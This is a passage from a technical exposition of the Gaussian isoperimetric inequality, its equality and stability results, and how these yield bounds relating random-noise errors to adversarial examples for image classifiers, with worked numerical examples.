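and the other half has the same form. The triangle inequality gives E√(U² + V²) ≥ √((E U)² + (E V)²) for any random quantities U and V. Take U = √(I(f₀)² + |∇f₀|²) and V = |f₀ − f₁|/2. The average of U is at least I(p), by the inequality for n − 1 coins, and the average of V is at least |p − q|/2. The two halves together then give the right side of the two-point inequality, which is at least I of the overall average.

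Each added coordinate uses the two-point inequality once more without weakening the bound, so the number of coins doesn't appear in the result. This is why the bound doesn't depend on dimension.

#### From coins to the Gaussian

The inequality for coin tosses extends to a function f of one Gaussian variable by evaluating f at the sum of k tosses, each ±1, divided by √k. By the central limit theorem, the distribution of this scaled sum approaches the standard normal as k grows. Flipping one coin changes the scaled sum by 2/√k, so half the resulting change in f is about f′/√k. The squares of these k terms add up to about f′², so the length of the discrete gradient approaches |f′|. For n variables, the same argument uses n separate blocks of k coins. Taking the limit on both sides of the coin-toss inequality gives Bobkov's inequality for Gaussian space.

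The extremal sets change in the limit from the cube to Gaussian space. On the cube, the natural counterpart of a half-space is the set of corners whose coordinates sum to less than some threshold. Bobkov computed that its discrete perimeter tends to √2·I(p) as the number of coordinates grows, about 41% above the lower bound his inequality gives for sets. Functions that vary smoothly over many coordinates come much closer to the bound, and the Gaussian limit involves only those functions.

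To get the perimeter form of the theorem for a set A, let f equal 1 on A and fall linearly to 0 over a shell of thickness ε around it. The gradient has length at most 1/ε and vanishes outside the shell, so E|∇f| is at most (γ(A_ε) − γ(A))/ε. I(f) is zero wherever f is 0 or 1, so its average is small when the shell is thin. Since √(I(f)² + |∇f|²) ≤ I(f) + |∇f|, letting ε go to 0 gives I(γ(A)) ≤ P(A).

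Bobkov noted that the link with symmetrals makes the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality essentially a two-dimensional fact. A set under a graph in the plane corresponds to a function of one variable, and the inequality for one variable extends to any number of variables by induction. He added that he was not sure this derivation was fully rigorous for all smooth functions.

### Uniqueness

None of these arguments immediately shows that half-spaces are the only extremal sets. Cagnetti and colleagues analysed an obstacle to proving this with Ehrhard's method. Suppose a planar set has downward half-lines as slices on the left, upward half-lines on the right and an empty slice between them. Symmetrisation turns the right-hand part upside down, which can leave the perimeter unchanged. Equality in one step therefore doesn't imply that a set equals its symmetral, even up to reflection. Ehrhard settled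 the question for sufficiently regular sets about a decade after the theorem. *On the cases of equality in Bobkov's inequality and Gaussian rearrangement* (Carlen and Kerce, 2001) settled the general case by finding every case of equality in Bobkov's inequality.

Their method builds on a proof by Michel Ledoux, which Mossel and Neeman (2015), in *Robust Dimension Free Isoperimetry in Gaussian Space*, summarise. Smooth f by averaging it over noise:

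P_t f(x) = E f(e^(−t)x + √(1 − e^(−2t)) Y), with Y a standard Gaussian point.

P_t f equals f at t = 0 and flattens towards the constant E f as t grows. If P_t f replaces f on the right side of Bobkov's inequality, that side has its original value at t = 0 and tends to I(E f) as t goes to infinity. Ledoux showed that it never increases with t, which proves the inequality.

Carlen and Kerce calculated how fast it falls. Let h_t = Φ⁻¹(P_t f). The total fall, which is the gap between the two sides, is at least the integral over all t of

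E [ φ(h_t) |H(h_t)|² / (1 + |∇h_t|²)^(3/2) ],

where H(h_t) is the matrix of second derivatives of h_t and |H|² is the sum of its squared entries. If the gap is zero, this matrix vanishes everywhere and h_t is a linear function for every t > 0. Letting t fall to zero, f must be either the indicator of a half-space (the function equal to 1 on it and 0 elsewhere) or a smooth ramp Φ(w·x + b) for some vector w and number b. For the half-space x·u ≤ a, for example, h_t is (a − e^(−t) x·u)/√(1 − e^(−2t)), which is linear. Barthe and Ivanisvili (2017), in *Bobkov's Inequality via Optimal Control Theory*, later obtained a characterisation of the extremal functions by a different route, based on dynamic programming.

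Half-spaces are also the only sets, up to measure zero, whose enlargements have the smallest possible measure, even at a single distance. Suppose γ(A) = Φ(a) and γ(A_r) = Φ(a + r) for some r > 0. As ρ grows, the threshold Φ⁻¹(γ(A_ρ)) rises at a rate of at least 1. It rises by exactly r between ρ = 0 and ρ = r, so it equals a + ρ for every ρ up to r. A_ρ therefore has the smallest possible perimeter for almost every such ρ, which makes it a half-space. As ρ shrinks to zero, these half-spaces shrink to a half-space that contains A and has the same measure, Φ(a), so the two sets differ only by a set of measure zero.

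### Near-extremal sets

An error set measured in practice will never meet the bound exactly, so it is useful to know how close to a half-space a set must be if it nearly meets the bound. Closeness is usually measured by the Fraenkel asymmetry α(A), the smallest measure of the symmetric difference between A and any half-space with the same measure. If A has measure μ ≤ ½, then α(A) is at most 2μ, which would mean that A overlaps no half-space of measure μ. Two opposite half-planes of total measure 0.01 have α = 0.01, since the best half-plane contains one of them and misses the other.

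Cianchi, Fusco, Maggi and Pratelli (2011) proved that α is at most a constant times √δ, where δ is the amount by which the perimeter of A exceeds that of the half-space. For small δ, a higher power of δ would give a stronger limit, but none holds for every set. Adding ripples of slope proportional to a small number ε to the boundary of a half-space changes the set by an amount proportional to ε, but increases the perimeter only by a fraction proportional to ε². Their constant depends on the dimension in an unspecified way, and their method makes it grow at least exponentially, so the bound can't be used in 3,072 dimensions.

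Mossel and Neeman removed the dependence on dimension, but with a far weaker rate. In *Robust Optimality of Gaussian Noise Stability*, they improved the rate for sets of measure one half and conjectured that √δ holds without dependence on dimension. Eldan (2013), in *A two-sided estimate for the Gaussian noise stability deficit*, came within a logarithmic factor of this. He measured closeness by the centroid, a set's Gaussian-weighted average position, which lies furthest from the origin for a half-space. Barchiesi, Brancolini and Julin (2014), in *Sharp Dimension Free Quantitative Estimates for the Gaussian Isoperimetric Inequality*, removed the logarithm. They penalised sets whose centroid lies far from the origin and showed that, for a small enough penalty, half-spaces still minimise the Gaussian surface area plus the penalty. The table evaluates each rate at δ = 10⁻⁶ with all constants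 set to 1, so it only compares the rates.

| Result | Constant independent of dimension | Limit on α | At δ = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cianchi and colleagues | no | √δ | 0.001 |
| Mossel and Neeman, first paper | yes | 1/√ln(1/δ) | 0.27 |
| Mossel and Neeman, second paper (measure ½) | yes | nearly δ^(1/4) | 0.03 |
| Eldan | yes | √(δ ln(1/α)) | 0.002 |
| Barchiesi and colleagues | yes | √δ | 0.001 |

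Barchiesi and colleagues give their constant explicitly. With the perimeter P normalised as in the previous section, their result is

α(A)² ≤ 96π (1 + a²) e^(−a²/2) (P(A) − φ(a)).

For a set of measure 0.01, the factor multiplying the perimeter gap is about 129. If the perimeter is 1% above the minimum, the gap is 0.00027 and the formula limits α to 0.19. This limit is useless because α cannot exceed 0.02 for such a set. The formula restricts the shape only when the perimeter is within about 0.012% of the minimum.

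### The stability of enlargements

The Gaussian isoperimetric bound for classifiers uses enlargements by a distance comparable with the noise scale, so a result about the perimeter alone is not enough. Barchiesi and Julin proved the corresponding theorem for enlargements. An absolute constant c > 0 exists such that, for every set A of measure Φ(a) in two or more dimensions and every r > 0,

γ(A_r) − Φ(a + r) ≥ c · e^(a²) · e^(−(|a| + r + 4)²/2) · r · α(A)².

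The left side is the amount by which the set's enlargement exceeds that of the half-space. The inequality does not depend on the dimension. An earlier result had α⁴ instead of α², and the exponent 2 is the best possible.

The main new step shows that the difference between A and a half-space cannot disappear as both sets grow. Let H be a half-space with the same measure as A. If we push the part of A outside H outwards by r, perpendicular to the boundary of H, it stays within distance r of A, so it lies in A_r but outside H_r. The push moves points to where the Gaussian density is lower, but for r ≤ 1 and a ≤ 0, the density falls by at most a factor of 5 for points that started within r of H. Points further out were already outside H_r. The part of A_r outside H_r therefore has at least a fifth of the measure of the part of A outside H.

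At every distance ρ between 0 and r, the set A_ρ still differs from every half-space, so by the result of Barchiesi and colleagues its perimeter exceeds the minimum by a multiple of α². Integrating over ρ gives an excess measure proportional to rα². If the excess is already large at some intermediate distance, the threshold of A_ρ stays ahead of the half-space's, because the isoperimetric inequality makes it rise at a rate of at least 1. The same reasoning extends the result from r = 1 to larger distances, with a factor that shrinks as r grows.

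#### Putting numbers into the formula

Barchiesi and Julin state that c can be 1/(48√(2π)) divided by 2,000 (4.2 × 10⁻⁶), and that this value is not optimal. The factors below are for a noise error rate of 1% and an enlargement by 2.33 noise scales, the distance at which a half-space reaches measure one half.

| Factor | Value at μ = 0.01, r = 2.33 |
|---|---|
| c | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| e^(a²), with a = −2.33 | 224 |
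| e^(−(\|a\| + r + 4)²/2) | 5.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| r | 2.33 |
| Product | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |

The guaranteed excess is 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁹ times α². Even at α = 0.02, the largest conceivable value, it is only 5 × 10⁻²³.

For two opposite half-planes, the formula gives a lower bound of about 10⁻²³ on the excess. The actual excess is 0.30, because enlarging the pair by 2.33 gives a set of measure 0.80, while enlarging the single half-plane by the same distance gives a set of measure 0.50.

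Suppose an estimate from a million noisy copies puts the measure of a classifier's enlarged error set at one half, the same as for a half-space. The standard error is 0.0005. Under the formula, an excess of that size is compatible with any α up to about 65 million, and α is at most 0.02, so the estimate doesn't constrain α. Resolving an excess of 5 × 10⁻²³ would take about 10⁴⁴ noisy copies. The theorem therefore can't be used to show that a measured error set close to the bound is also close to a half-space.

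The loss seems to come from the proof rather than the geometry. The 4 inside the exponent alone reduces the guarantee by a factor of about 4 × 10¹¹, and Barchiesi and Julin write that they do not know the best dependence on a and r. A simple family of sets suggests what a sharper theorem might give. In this family, the boundary of the half-plane is bent slightly, from the line t = −2.33 to the parabola t = −2.33 + ε(z² − 1), with a tiny shift to keep the measure at 0.01. To leading order in ε, a direct calculation gives α = 0.026ε and an excess at r = 2.33 of 0.93ε², which is about 1,400 times α². The theorem's guarantee for the same sets is smaller by a factor of roughly 10²². If a constant near 1,400 held for every set, an excess below 0.0005 would limit α to 0.0006, and a set that close to the bound would have to agree with some half-space on about 97% of its measure. No such constant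 has been proved, so evidence that real error sets are nearly flat has to come from examining them directly, for instance in plots of trained networks.

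## 2016–2018: from linear classifiers to bounds for any classifier

Researchers first worked out the relation between random noise and adversarial errors for flat decision boundaries, where it is exact. Between 2016 and 2018 they extended it to slightly curved boundaries. They then extended it to all classifiers by making assumptions about the data instead of the boundary.

### Flat boundaries

For a clean input x0 on the correct side of a flat boundary, at distance b from it, the noise error rate is, as before,

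μ = Φ(−b/σ).

Apply Φ⁻¹ to both sides and multiply by −σ:

b = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The right-hand side is the same as in the Gaussian isoperimetric bound, but here it is the exact distance from the clean input to its nearest error. This equality depends entirely on the boundary being flat. Ford and colleagues credit this observation to 2016 and 2018 papers by Alhussein Fawzi and his co-authors.

Once b is known, the formula predicts the error rate at every other noise scale. An input with 1% errors at σ = 0.1 has b = 0.233. Doubling the noise should raise the rate to Φ(−1.16), about 12%, and halving it should lower the rate to about two in a million. If the measured rates don't follow this curve, the boundary around that input isn't flat.

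With more than two classes, a linear classifier's error set is a union of half-spaces, one for each wrong label, and the error rate μ determines only a range for the distance b. The error set contains the nearest half-space, so μ is at least Φ(−b/σ). With K classes, μ is at most (K − 1)Φ(−b/σ). For ten classes and a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, b lies between 0.233 and 0.306.

### Random directions and random subspaces

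Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, compared the shortest perturbation that changes a classifier's label with the shortest one along a random direction. If the boundary is flat and the input is a distance b from it, the adversarial perturbation has length b. Let w be the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary and v a random unit vector. Moving the input a distance t along v or −v, whichever points towards the boundary, brings it t|v·w| closer, so it reaches the boundary after a distance b/|v·w|. In n dimensions |v·w| is typically about 1/√n, so the random perturbation must be about √n times longer than the adversarial one.

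For n = 3,072 and b = 0.233, b√n is 12.9. The distance varies a lot between directions because some are almost parallel to the boundary. Under the normal approximation for v·w, the distance is more than 19.1 in half of all directions, and between 0.51 and 16 times b√n in the middle 90%. Noise of scale σ has length about σ√n, which equals b√n when σ = b. The Gaussian formula then gives an error rate of Φ(−1), or 16%, which is consistent with these distances.

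Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who can choose the best perturbation, but only within a random subspace of m dimensions. The best direction in the subspace is the projection of w onto it, and the attacker needs a perturbation of length b divided by the length of that projection. Projecting a fixed vector onto a random subspace gives the same distribution of lengths as keeping the first m coordinates of a random unit vector. The n squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, so m of them sum to about m/n. The attacker's perturbation therefore has length about

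b√(n/m).

This distance equals the adversarial distance b when m = n and the random-direction distance b√n when m = 1. An attacker restricted to 31 random dimensions out of 3,072 needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker needs, or about 2.3 when b = 0.233.

Fawzi and colleagues proved this with explicit constants that do not depend on n. For a chosen δ, the squared length lies between ζ₁ and ζ₂ times b²n/m with probability above 1 − 2(K + 1)δ. At δ = 0.05, both constants are between 0.8 and 1.3 once m is at least 250. At m = 1 they are 0.096 and 1,087, so the theorem allows lengths from 0.3 to 33 times b√n. The probability bound at δ = 0.05 is 70% for two classes but negative for ten. Problems with many classes therefore need a smaller δ, which widens the range.

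### Boundaries that bend

A neural network's boundary is not flat, so Fawzi and colleagues asked how much it can bend before the √(n/m) rule fails. They measured bending by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary and touches it at a given point. R is the smallest radius among these balls over the whole boundary, and the curvature is 1/R, so a flat boundary has infinite R.

The required size of R follows from a rough calculation. A sphere of radius R departs from its tangent plane by about s²/(2R) at a sideways distance s. A perturbation of length b√(n/m) is almost entirely sideways when m is much smaller than n, so over that distance the boundary departs from the plane by about b²n/(2mR). The flat calculation remains accurate if this is much less than b, which requires R to be much larger than bn/(2m). The condition in the theorem has the same form:

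R ≥ 5ζ₂ · bn/m.

When it holds for the classes nearest to the input, the √(n/m) rule is accurate up to a further factor between 0.875 and 1.45.

This condition is hard to meet. For b = 0.233, n = 3,072, m = 31 and δ = 0.05, R must be at least about 280, while the cube that contains all possible CIFAR-10 images has a diagonal of only 55. For a single random direction, the radius must be nearly 4 million. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Fawzi and colleagues did not measure R for real networks, because it is hard to estimate in high dimension, and instead tested the √(n/m) rule itself.

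They tested LeNet, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST (784-pixel images of handwritten digits), and two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet. For 1,000 images per network, they divided the length of the shortest label-changing perturbation in a random m-dimensional subspace by the length of the shortest one overall, and then by √(n/m). A value of 1 means the rule is exact. The averages stayed between 1.00 and 1.10 as m fell from n to n/100. At n/100, the standard deviation was 0.34 for MNIST but only 0.06 to 0.08 for ImageNet.

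Two-dimensional plots of the boundaries also looked nearly flat, except where the boundaries of two classes meet. Fawzi and colleagues also built a subspace from shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". Adding a combination of these words to an image changed its label without visibly changing the image.

These results support the flat model for clean images, but both lengths came from a search algorithm that may miss the true minimum. The smallest subspaces in the ImageNet test also had over a thousand dimensions, so the averages do not show whether the model holds for single random directions.

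### Other kinds of noise

Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) studied many kinds of random noise in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*. They defined a classifier's robustness to noise as the smallest scale at which the noise changes the label with probability ε.

Their first family is Gaussian noise with any covariance matrix Σ, normalised so that the variances of all coordinates add up to 1. Along the unit normal w, this noise has standard deviation √(wᵀΣw). Repeating the calculation for a flat boundary gives the exact scale

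b / (−Φ⁻¹(ε) · √(wᵀΣw)).

When every coordinate has variance 1/n, this scale is b√n/(−Φ⁻¹(ε)), or 0.43b√n at ε = 1%. The paper's general theorem gives limits of 0.33b√n and 1.10b√n for the same case. The scale can be far larger if the noise is concentrated in directions that the classifier ignores.

The second family is noise drawn uniformly from an ℓp ball, the set of perturbations whose ℓp length is at most 1. Small p produces sparse noise, like scattered black and white specks. With p = ∞, every coordinate varies independently within the same limits, roughly like the error from storing an image with fewer brightness levels.

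For a linear classifier and p = ∞, the ratio between the sizes of random and adversarial perturbations is of order |w|₁/|w|₂, the sum of the absolute weights divided by the Euclidean length of the weight vector. If the classifier depends on a single pixel, the ratio is 1 and random noise is about as harmful as an attack. If the weights point in a random direction, the ratio is about 0.8√n, or 44 for a CIFAR-10 image.

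To extend these results to neural networks, Franceschi and colleagues assumed that the boundary near the input lies between two parallel planes. This condition is local and, unlike a condition on curvature, allows the corners found in many networks' boundaries. If the planes lie a distance γb on either side of the nearest boundary point, the limits for the linear case change by factors of only 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

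They then fitted one constant, 0.72, to a linear classifier that separates the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. With the same constant and ε = 1.5%, their formula closely predicted the robustness of VGG-19 on 200 ImageNet images for every p they tried. Reusing the constant makes this a better test than fitting a new one. The formula also predicted how far the number of brightness levels in 8,000 images could be reduced before VGG-19 changed its label. For most images, the limit was about 3 bits.

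The predictions were less accurate for noise added only to nearly white pixels. Over 30,000 images, the ratio of random to adversarial perturbation size mostly fell between the predicted limits of ½√n and 2√n, but it exceeded the upper limit for some images with large white areas. Franceschi and colleagues suggest that white pixels often belong to the background, so the boundary's direction is not random with respect to them.

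### Two concentric spheres

All these results require a nearly flat boundary, which a trained network isn't guaranteed to have. Two papers from 2018 assumed nothing about the boundary and specified the distribution of the data instead. Dohmatob (2020), in *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness*, places them in different groups. The first derives nearby errors from the classifier's errors on ordinary data, so it doesn't apply to a classifier that makes none. The second applies to every classifier, including a perfect one.

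*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), also known as *Adversarial Spheres*, studies points on two spheres centered at the origin, with radii 1 and 1.3. Each point is equally likely to come from either sphere, and its label is the sphere it came from. A classifier that compares a point's distance from the origin with 1.15 is perfect, and every data point is 0.15 from its boundary.

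Let E be the set of points on the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and μ its share of that sphere. The theorem bounds the average distance from a random point on the sphere to E:

average distance ≤ a constant times −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n.

By Lévy's theorem, a cap has the greatest average distance from a random point among all sets of a given share, so the bound only needs to be computed for caps. On the unit sphere, a cap of share μ begins at a height of about −Φ⁻¹(μ)/√n above the equator, and a typical point, which lies near the equator, must travel about that far to reach it. (The proof sketch multiplies this distance by √2, but near the equator the factor should be 1. The unspecified constant in the theorem hides the difference.)

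With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about 0.10, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. Raising that limit to 0.21 would require an error rate of about 1 in 600,000.

Gilmer and colleagues compared trained networks of three architectures with this limit: a network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, one with eight hidden layers of 2,000 units (29 million parameters), and a "quadratic" network that squares its hidden values and adds them up. They trained each on five amounts of data, with four random starts per amount, for 60 models. They estimated error rates from a million random points. To estimate distances, they searched step by step along the sphere for errors, starting from 100 random points. The measured distances were all close to the limit, and a few were slightly above it, which noise in the estimates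 can explain.

This agreement covers only models whose error rates were large enough to measure. For one very accurate network with two hidden layers, Gilmer and colleagues found no errors among 10 million random points on each sphere, yet the average distance to an error on the inner sphere was only 0.18. A cap at that average distance would contain roughly 3 in every 100,000 points, so the sample would have hit it a few hundred times. The network's errors must therefore form a much smaller set than that cap, spread out enough to come near most points, and their average distance was well below the limit for the network's error rate.

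The quadratic network shows how such errors arise. Its boundary is an ellipsoid, and it classifies every point correctly only if all 500 of the ellipsoid's coefficients lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million examples, more than 300 coefficients were outside this range, but the estimated error rate was 10⁻¹¹ or lower. A typical point's squared length is spread about evenly across all 500 directions, so the errors in the coefficients average out. An attacker can cause a misclassification by moving the point along a direction whose coefficient is far outside the range. With unlimited training data, the same network learned a perfect boundary, to which the theorem doesn't apply.

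### Data as a smooth image of a Gaussian

The second paper, *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, is by Alhussein, Hamza and Omar Fawzi. They assume that a function g turns a latent vector z, drawn from a standard Gaussian, into an image g(z). Image generators of the time worked this way, with a neural network as g. They also assume that g is smooth, so that a small change in z makes a small change in the image.

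The simplest version of the smoothness assumption is that g is a Lipschitz map, which stretches distances by at most a fixed factor L:

|g(z) − g(z′)| ≤ L|z − z′| for all z and z′.

Such a map extends the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality from latent space to images. Let S be any set of images that contains a generated image with probability μ.

1. Let A be the set of latent vectors z for which g(z) is in S. Its Gaussian measure is μ.

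2. By the isoperimetric inequality, the enlargement A_r has measure at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r).

3. Every z in A_r is within r of some z′ in A, so the image g(z) is within Lr of g(z′), which is in S.

A generated image therefore lies within Lr of S with probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r). For μ below one half, choosing r = −Φ⁻¹(μ) shows that the median distance to S is at most −LΦ⁻¹(μ). The Lipschitz constant takes the place of the noise scale. (Adding noise to one image is itself such a map, z → x0 + σz with L = σ.)

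For a classifier with K classes, let p_i be the share of generated images with label i, and let a_i = Φ⁻¹(1 − p_i). Take S to be all images with any other label, which has probability 1 − p_i = Φ(a_i). At least Φ(a_i + r) of all images are in S or within Lr of it. Removing those in S leaves at least Φ(a_i + r) − Φ(a_i) that have label i and lie within Lr of a different label. Adding up over the classes, with η = Lr, gives Theorem 1 of the paper:

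P[the label changes within distance η] ≥ Σ_i (Φ(a_i + η/L) − Φ(a_i)).

The paper's more general version replaces the constant L with a function that limits how far apart two images can be, given the distance between their latent points.

For two equally common classes, both a_i are 0 and the sum is 2Φ(η/L) − 1. At η = 2L this is 95%. The paper also gives a simpler formula for any classifier in which no class has more than half of the images:

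P[the label changes within distance η] ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2).

At η = 2L this bound is 1 − 1.253 × 0.135 = 0.83, so more than 80% of images lie within twice the Lipschitz constant of a class change. The simplified bound is considerably looser than the original sum, which is at least 95% under the same condition and 99.5% for ten equally common classes.

Whether 2L is a small change depends on the size of the images. If we scale the images so that their average length equals that of the latent vectors, that length is at least √(D − 1), where D is the number of latent coordinates. With L = 1, a perturbation of length 2 is about 20% of a typical image's length when D = 100 and 2% when D = 10,000. The theorem is therefore strong when the latent space has many dimensions and L is much smaller than √D.

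Theorem 1 is about changes of label rather than errors, so it also applies to a perfect classifier and to the labels a person would give. Some generated images may be close to a different label because they are close to images that really belong to another class.

#### Flat boundaries again

The bound is exact when g stretches distances by exactly L and the classifier divides latent space into two half-spaces. Even then, the boundary in image space can be strongly curved. At the other extreme, the paper describes a classifier that colours latent space like a checkerboard, with cells of side 1. The chance that a random latent vector is within 0.05 of the other colour is at least 1 − 0.95^D, or 99.4% for D = 100, compared with 4% for a flat boundary through the origin.

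The theorem measures the distance to another generated image with a different label, and an attacker who can use any image may need a smaller change. The paper shows that any classifier can be modified so that this smaller change is still at least half the distance within the generated images. The modified classifier replaces its input with the nearest generated image and then applies the original classifier. Suppose it gives different labels to a generated image x and an input x′ at distance t from x. The generated image nearest to x′ is at most t from x′, and so at most 2t from x, and it has the same label as x′.

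Another theorem covers attacks that work on two classifiers at once. If the two disagree on at most 1% of generated images, and no class contains more than 49% of them, then for at least 81% of images, a single perturbation of length at most 2L changes both classifiers' labels.

#### Measured distances

The paper tested the bound with a generator with 100 latent dimensions, trained on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of generated images change label, divided by the average length of the latent vectors or images.

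| Distance measured | SVHN: bound | SVHN: classifiers | CIFAR-10: bound | CIFAR-10: classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In latent space | 0.016 | 0.0061–0.0066 | 0.016 | 0.0025–0.0036 |
| To another generated image | 0.36 | 0.031–0.033 | 0.10 | 0.0048–0.0083 |
| To any image | 0.36 | 0.0039–0.014 | 0.10 | 0.0002–0.0020 |

The latent bound of 0.016 follows from the formula. With ten equal classes, a quarter of the images lie within a latent distance of 0.158 of another class, and dividing by the length of a latent vector, about 10, gives 0.016. The SVHN classifiers were within a factor of three of this bound.

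In image space the gaps were much larger. For CIFAR-10, the bound was 50 times the measured distance to the nearest image with a different predicted label, even for the best classifier, which had been trained on adversarial examples. Part of the gap may come from the smoothness estimate, which assumes that g stretches distances in every direction as much as it does in its worst direction. Either way, the bound did not limit these networks' robustness.

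### Real data

The theorems assume that data lie on a sphere or come from a smooth function of a Gaussian, which need not be true of real photographs. Gilmer and colleagues tested the sphere case on MNIST. On a sphere the data vary equally in all directions, so every half-space that cuts off 1% of the points is equally close to the rest, but MNIST images vary much more in some directions than in others. The researchers cut off 1% of the images with a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction of greatest variation. The average distance from a test image to this artificial error set was 6.59.

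An ordinary convolutional network with a 0.7% error rate had an average distance of 1.3 to the nearest error, and a network trained on adversarial examples reached an estimated 5.0 with a 1.4% error rate. No theorem that uses only the error rate can put the limit for MNIST below 6.59 at a 1% error rate, and robustness could increase greatly without a lower error rate.

The smooth generator has a different weakness, which is that the theorem remains true but is useless for well-separated classes. Suppose the images form two equally common groups separated by a gap of width G, with only 1% of images in the gap. The latent vectors for the two groups must then be at least G/L apart. But each group holds 49.5% of the Gaussian measure, and by the isoperimetric inequality two such sets can be at most 2Φ⁻¹(0.505) = 0.025 apart, so L is at least 40G. The theorem then guarantees only that most images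 lie within 2L of a class change, a distance of at least 80G, while a boundary through the middle of the gap is at least G/2 from 99% of the images.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (*Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, 2022) proved that any generator that transforms a Gaussian and has a small Lipschitz constant must produce a distribution measurably different from one with well-separated groups. They confirmed the effect on image data and found that diffusion models, which build an image through many small steps, do not have this limitation.

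The paper on smooth generators had already partly addressed this problem with a more general smoothness condition, which allows a jump between separate groups of images but adds the jump to the bound. It also covers generators that only approximate the true distribution. If δ is the average distance images must move to turn one distribution into the other, then for a Lipschitz generator with ten equal classes, the average distance to a label change is at most 0.47L + δ. This bound is useful only when both L and δ are small compared with the norm of a typical image.

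The three Fawzis also use their theorem to argue that, if human vision is robust to small perturbations, a smooth generator with a very high-dimensional latent space cannot accurately model natural images, because the theorem would apply to people too. At 100 latent dimensions, the bounds were too loose to contradict human robustness.

*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class puts a large share of its probability into a small volume. The two spheres meet this condition, and the classifier that compares lengths with 1.15 is robust to perturbations shorter than 0.15. Whether photographs are concentrated enough is an empirical question. Ford and colleagues, who call the distributions in such theorems "toy" ones, did not need to answer it, because the Gaussian in their bound describes the noise instead of the data.

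## 2019: the bound for noisy inputs, derived and worked with numbers

Whoever runs a noise experiment chooses the Gaussian and so knows it exactly, and Ford and colleagues built their theorem on that fact. It is the bound stated in the opening section. For noisy copies X of a clean input x0, and a noise error rate μ below one half,

median of d(X, E) ≤ −σΦ⁻¹(μ),

with equality when E is a half-space.

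### The derivation

1. Rescale. Subtract x0 from X and divide by σ to get a standard Gaussian point Z. Do the same to every point of E and call the result A. Then X is in E exactly when Z is in A, so γ(A) = μ. Dividing by σ shrinks all distances by the same factor, so X is within r of E exactly when Z is within r/σ of A.

2. Apply the isoperimetric inequality to A. Its threshold is Φ⁻¹(μ), so its enlargement by r/σ has measure at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ). In terms of the noisy copies,

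P[d(X, E) ≤ r] ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ).

3. Set the right-hand side to one half. Since Φ(0) = ½, this means Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/σ = 0, or r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

4. At this r, at least half of the noisy copies have an error within r, so the median distance is at most r.

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, step 3 gives r = 0.1 × 2.326 = 0.233.

Ford and colleagues do the last two steps in the opposite order. They start at the median distance m, take the probability of an error within m to be exactly one half, and conclude that Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + m/σ) ≤ ½. That probability can exceed one half if E comes arbitrarily close to every point, as the rational points do in the section on the isoperimetric inequality, but then the median distance is zero and the bound still holds.

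The limit shrinks as μ grows, so replacing μ with any smaller positive number still gives a valid limit. This matters when the error rate is estimated from a finite sample.

### What the theorem assumes

The four steps require only independent Gaussian noise of the same scale in every coordinate and an error set with a well-defined probability. They don't depend on the classifier's architecture or training. The clean input x0 is a fixed point and could be a photograph, a drawing or a list of random numbers. Ford and colleagues take x0 to be a correctly classified image, but the proof doesn't use that assumption.

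Earlier theorems of this kind needed more assumptions because they were about ordinary test inputs. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* assumed a smooth generator. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, assumed that test inputs come from a concentrated distribution, meaning that most points are close to any set that holds at least half of the probability. They left open whether images satisfy this assumption.

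Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness*, assumed that the inputs of each class satisfy Talagrand's transportation-cost inequality. This condition limits how far probability has to move to turn the distribution P into any other distribution Q:

W(Q, P) ≤ σ√(2 KL(Q‖P)).

W is the smallest root-mean-square distance that achieves the move. KL is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how much Q differs from P, and σ is what Dohmatob calls the natural noise level of the class. Gaussians and many other smooth distributions with a single peak satisfy the condition, but it is much harder to establish whether photographs of cats do.

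Copies of a single image with Gaussian noise added meet both conditions by construction. The arguments in these two papers therefore apply to them too, and give an independent check on the numbers below.

### Beyond the median

The inequality in step 2 holds at every distance r, so it limits every quantile. Setting its right-hand side to a share p instead of one half shows that at least that share of the noisy copies have an error within

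σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(μ)).

For σ = 0.1 and μ = 0.01, the limits are as follows.

| Share of noisy copies | Have an error within |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.104 |
| 25% | 0.165 |
| 50% | 0.233 |
| 75% | 0.300 |
| 90% | 0.361 |
| 99% | 0.465 |
| 99.9% | 0.542 |

A half-space attains all of these limits at once. Suppose we draw 1,000 noisy copies and sort their distances to E, then do the same for a half-space with the same error rate. Up to sampling noise, each distance in the first list is at most the corresponding distance in the second.

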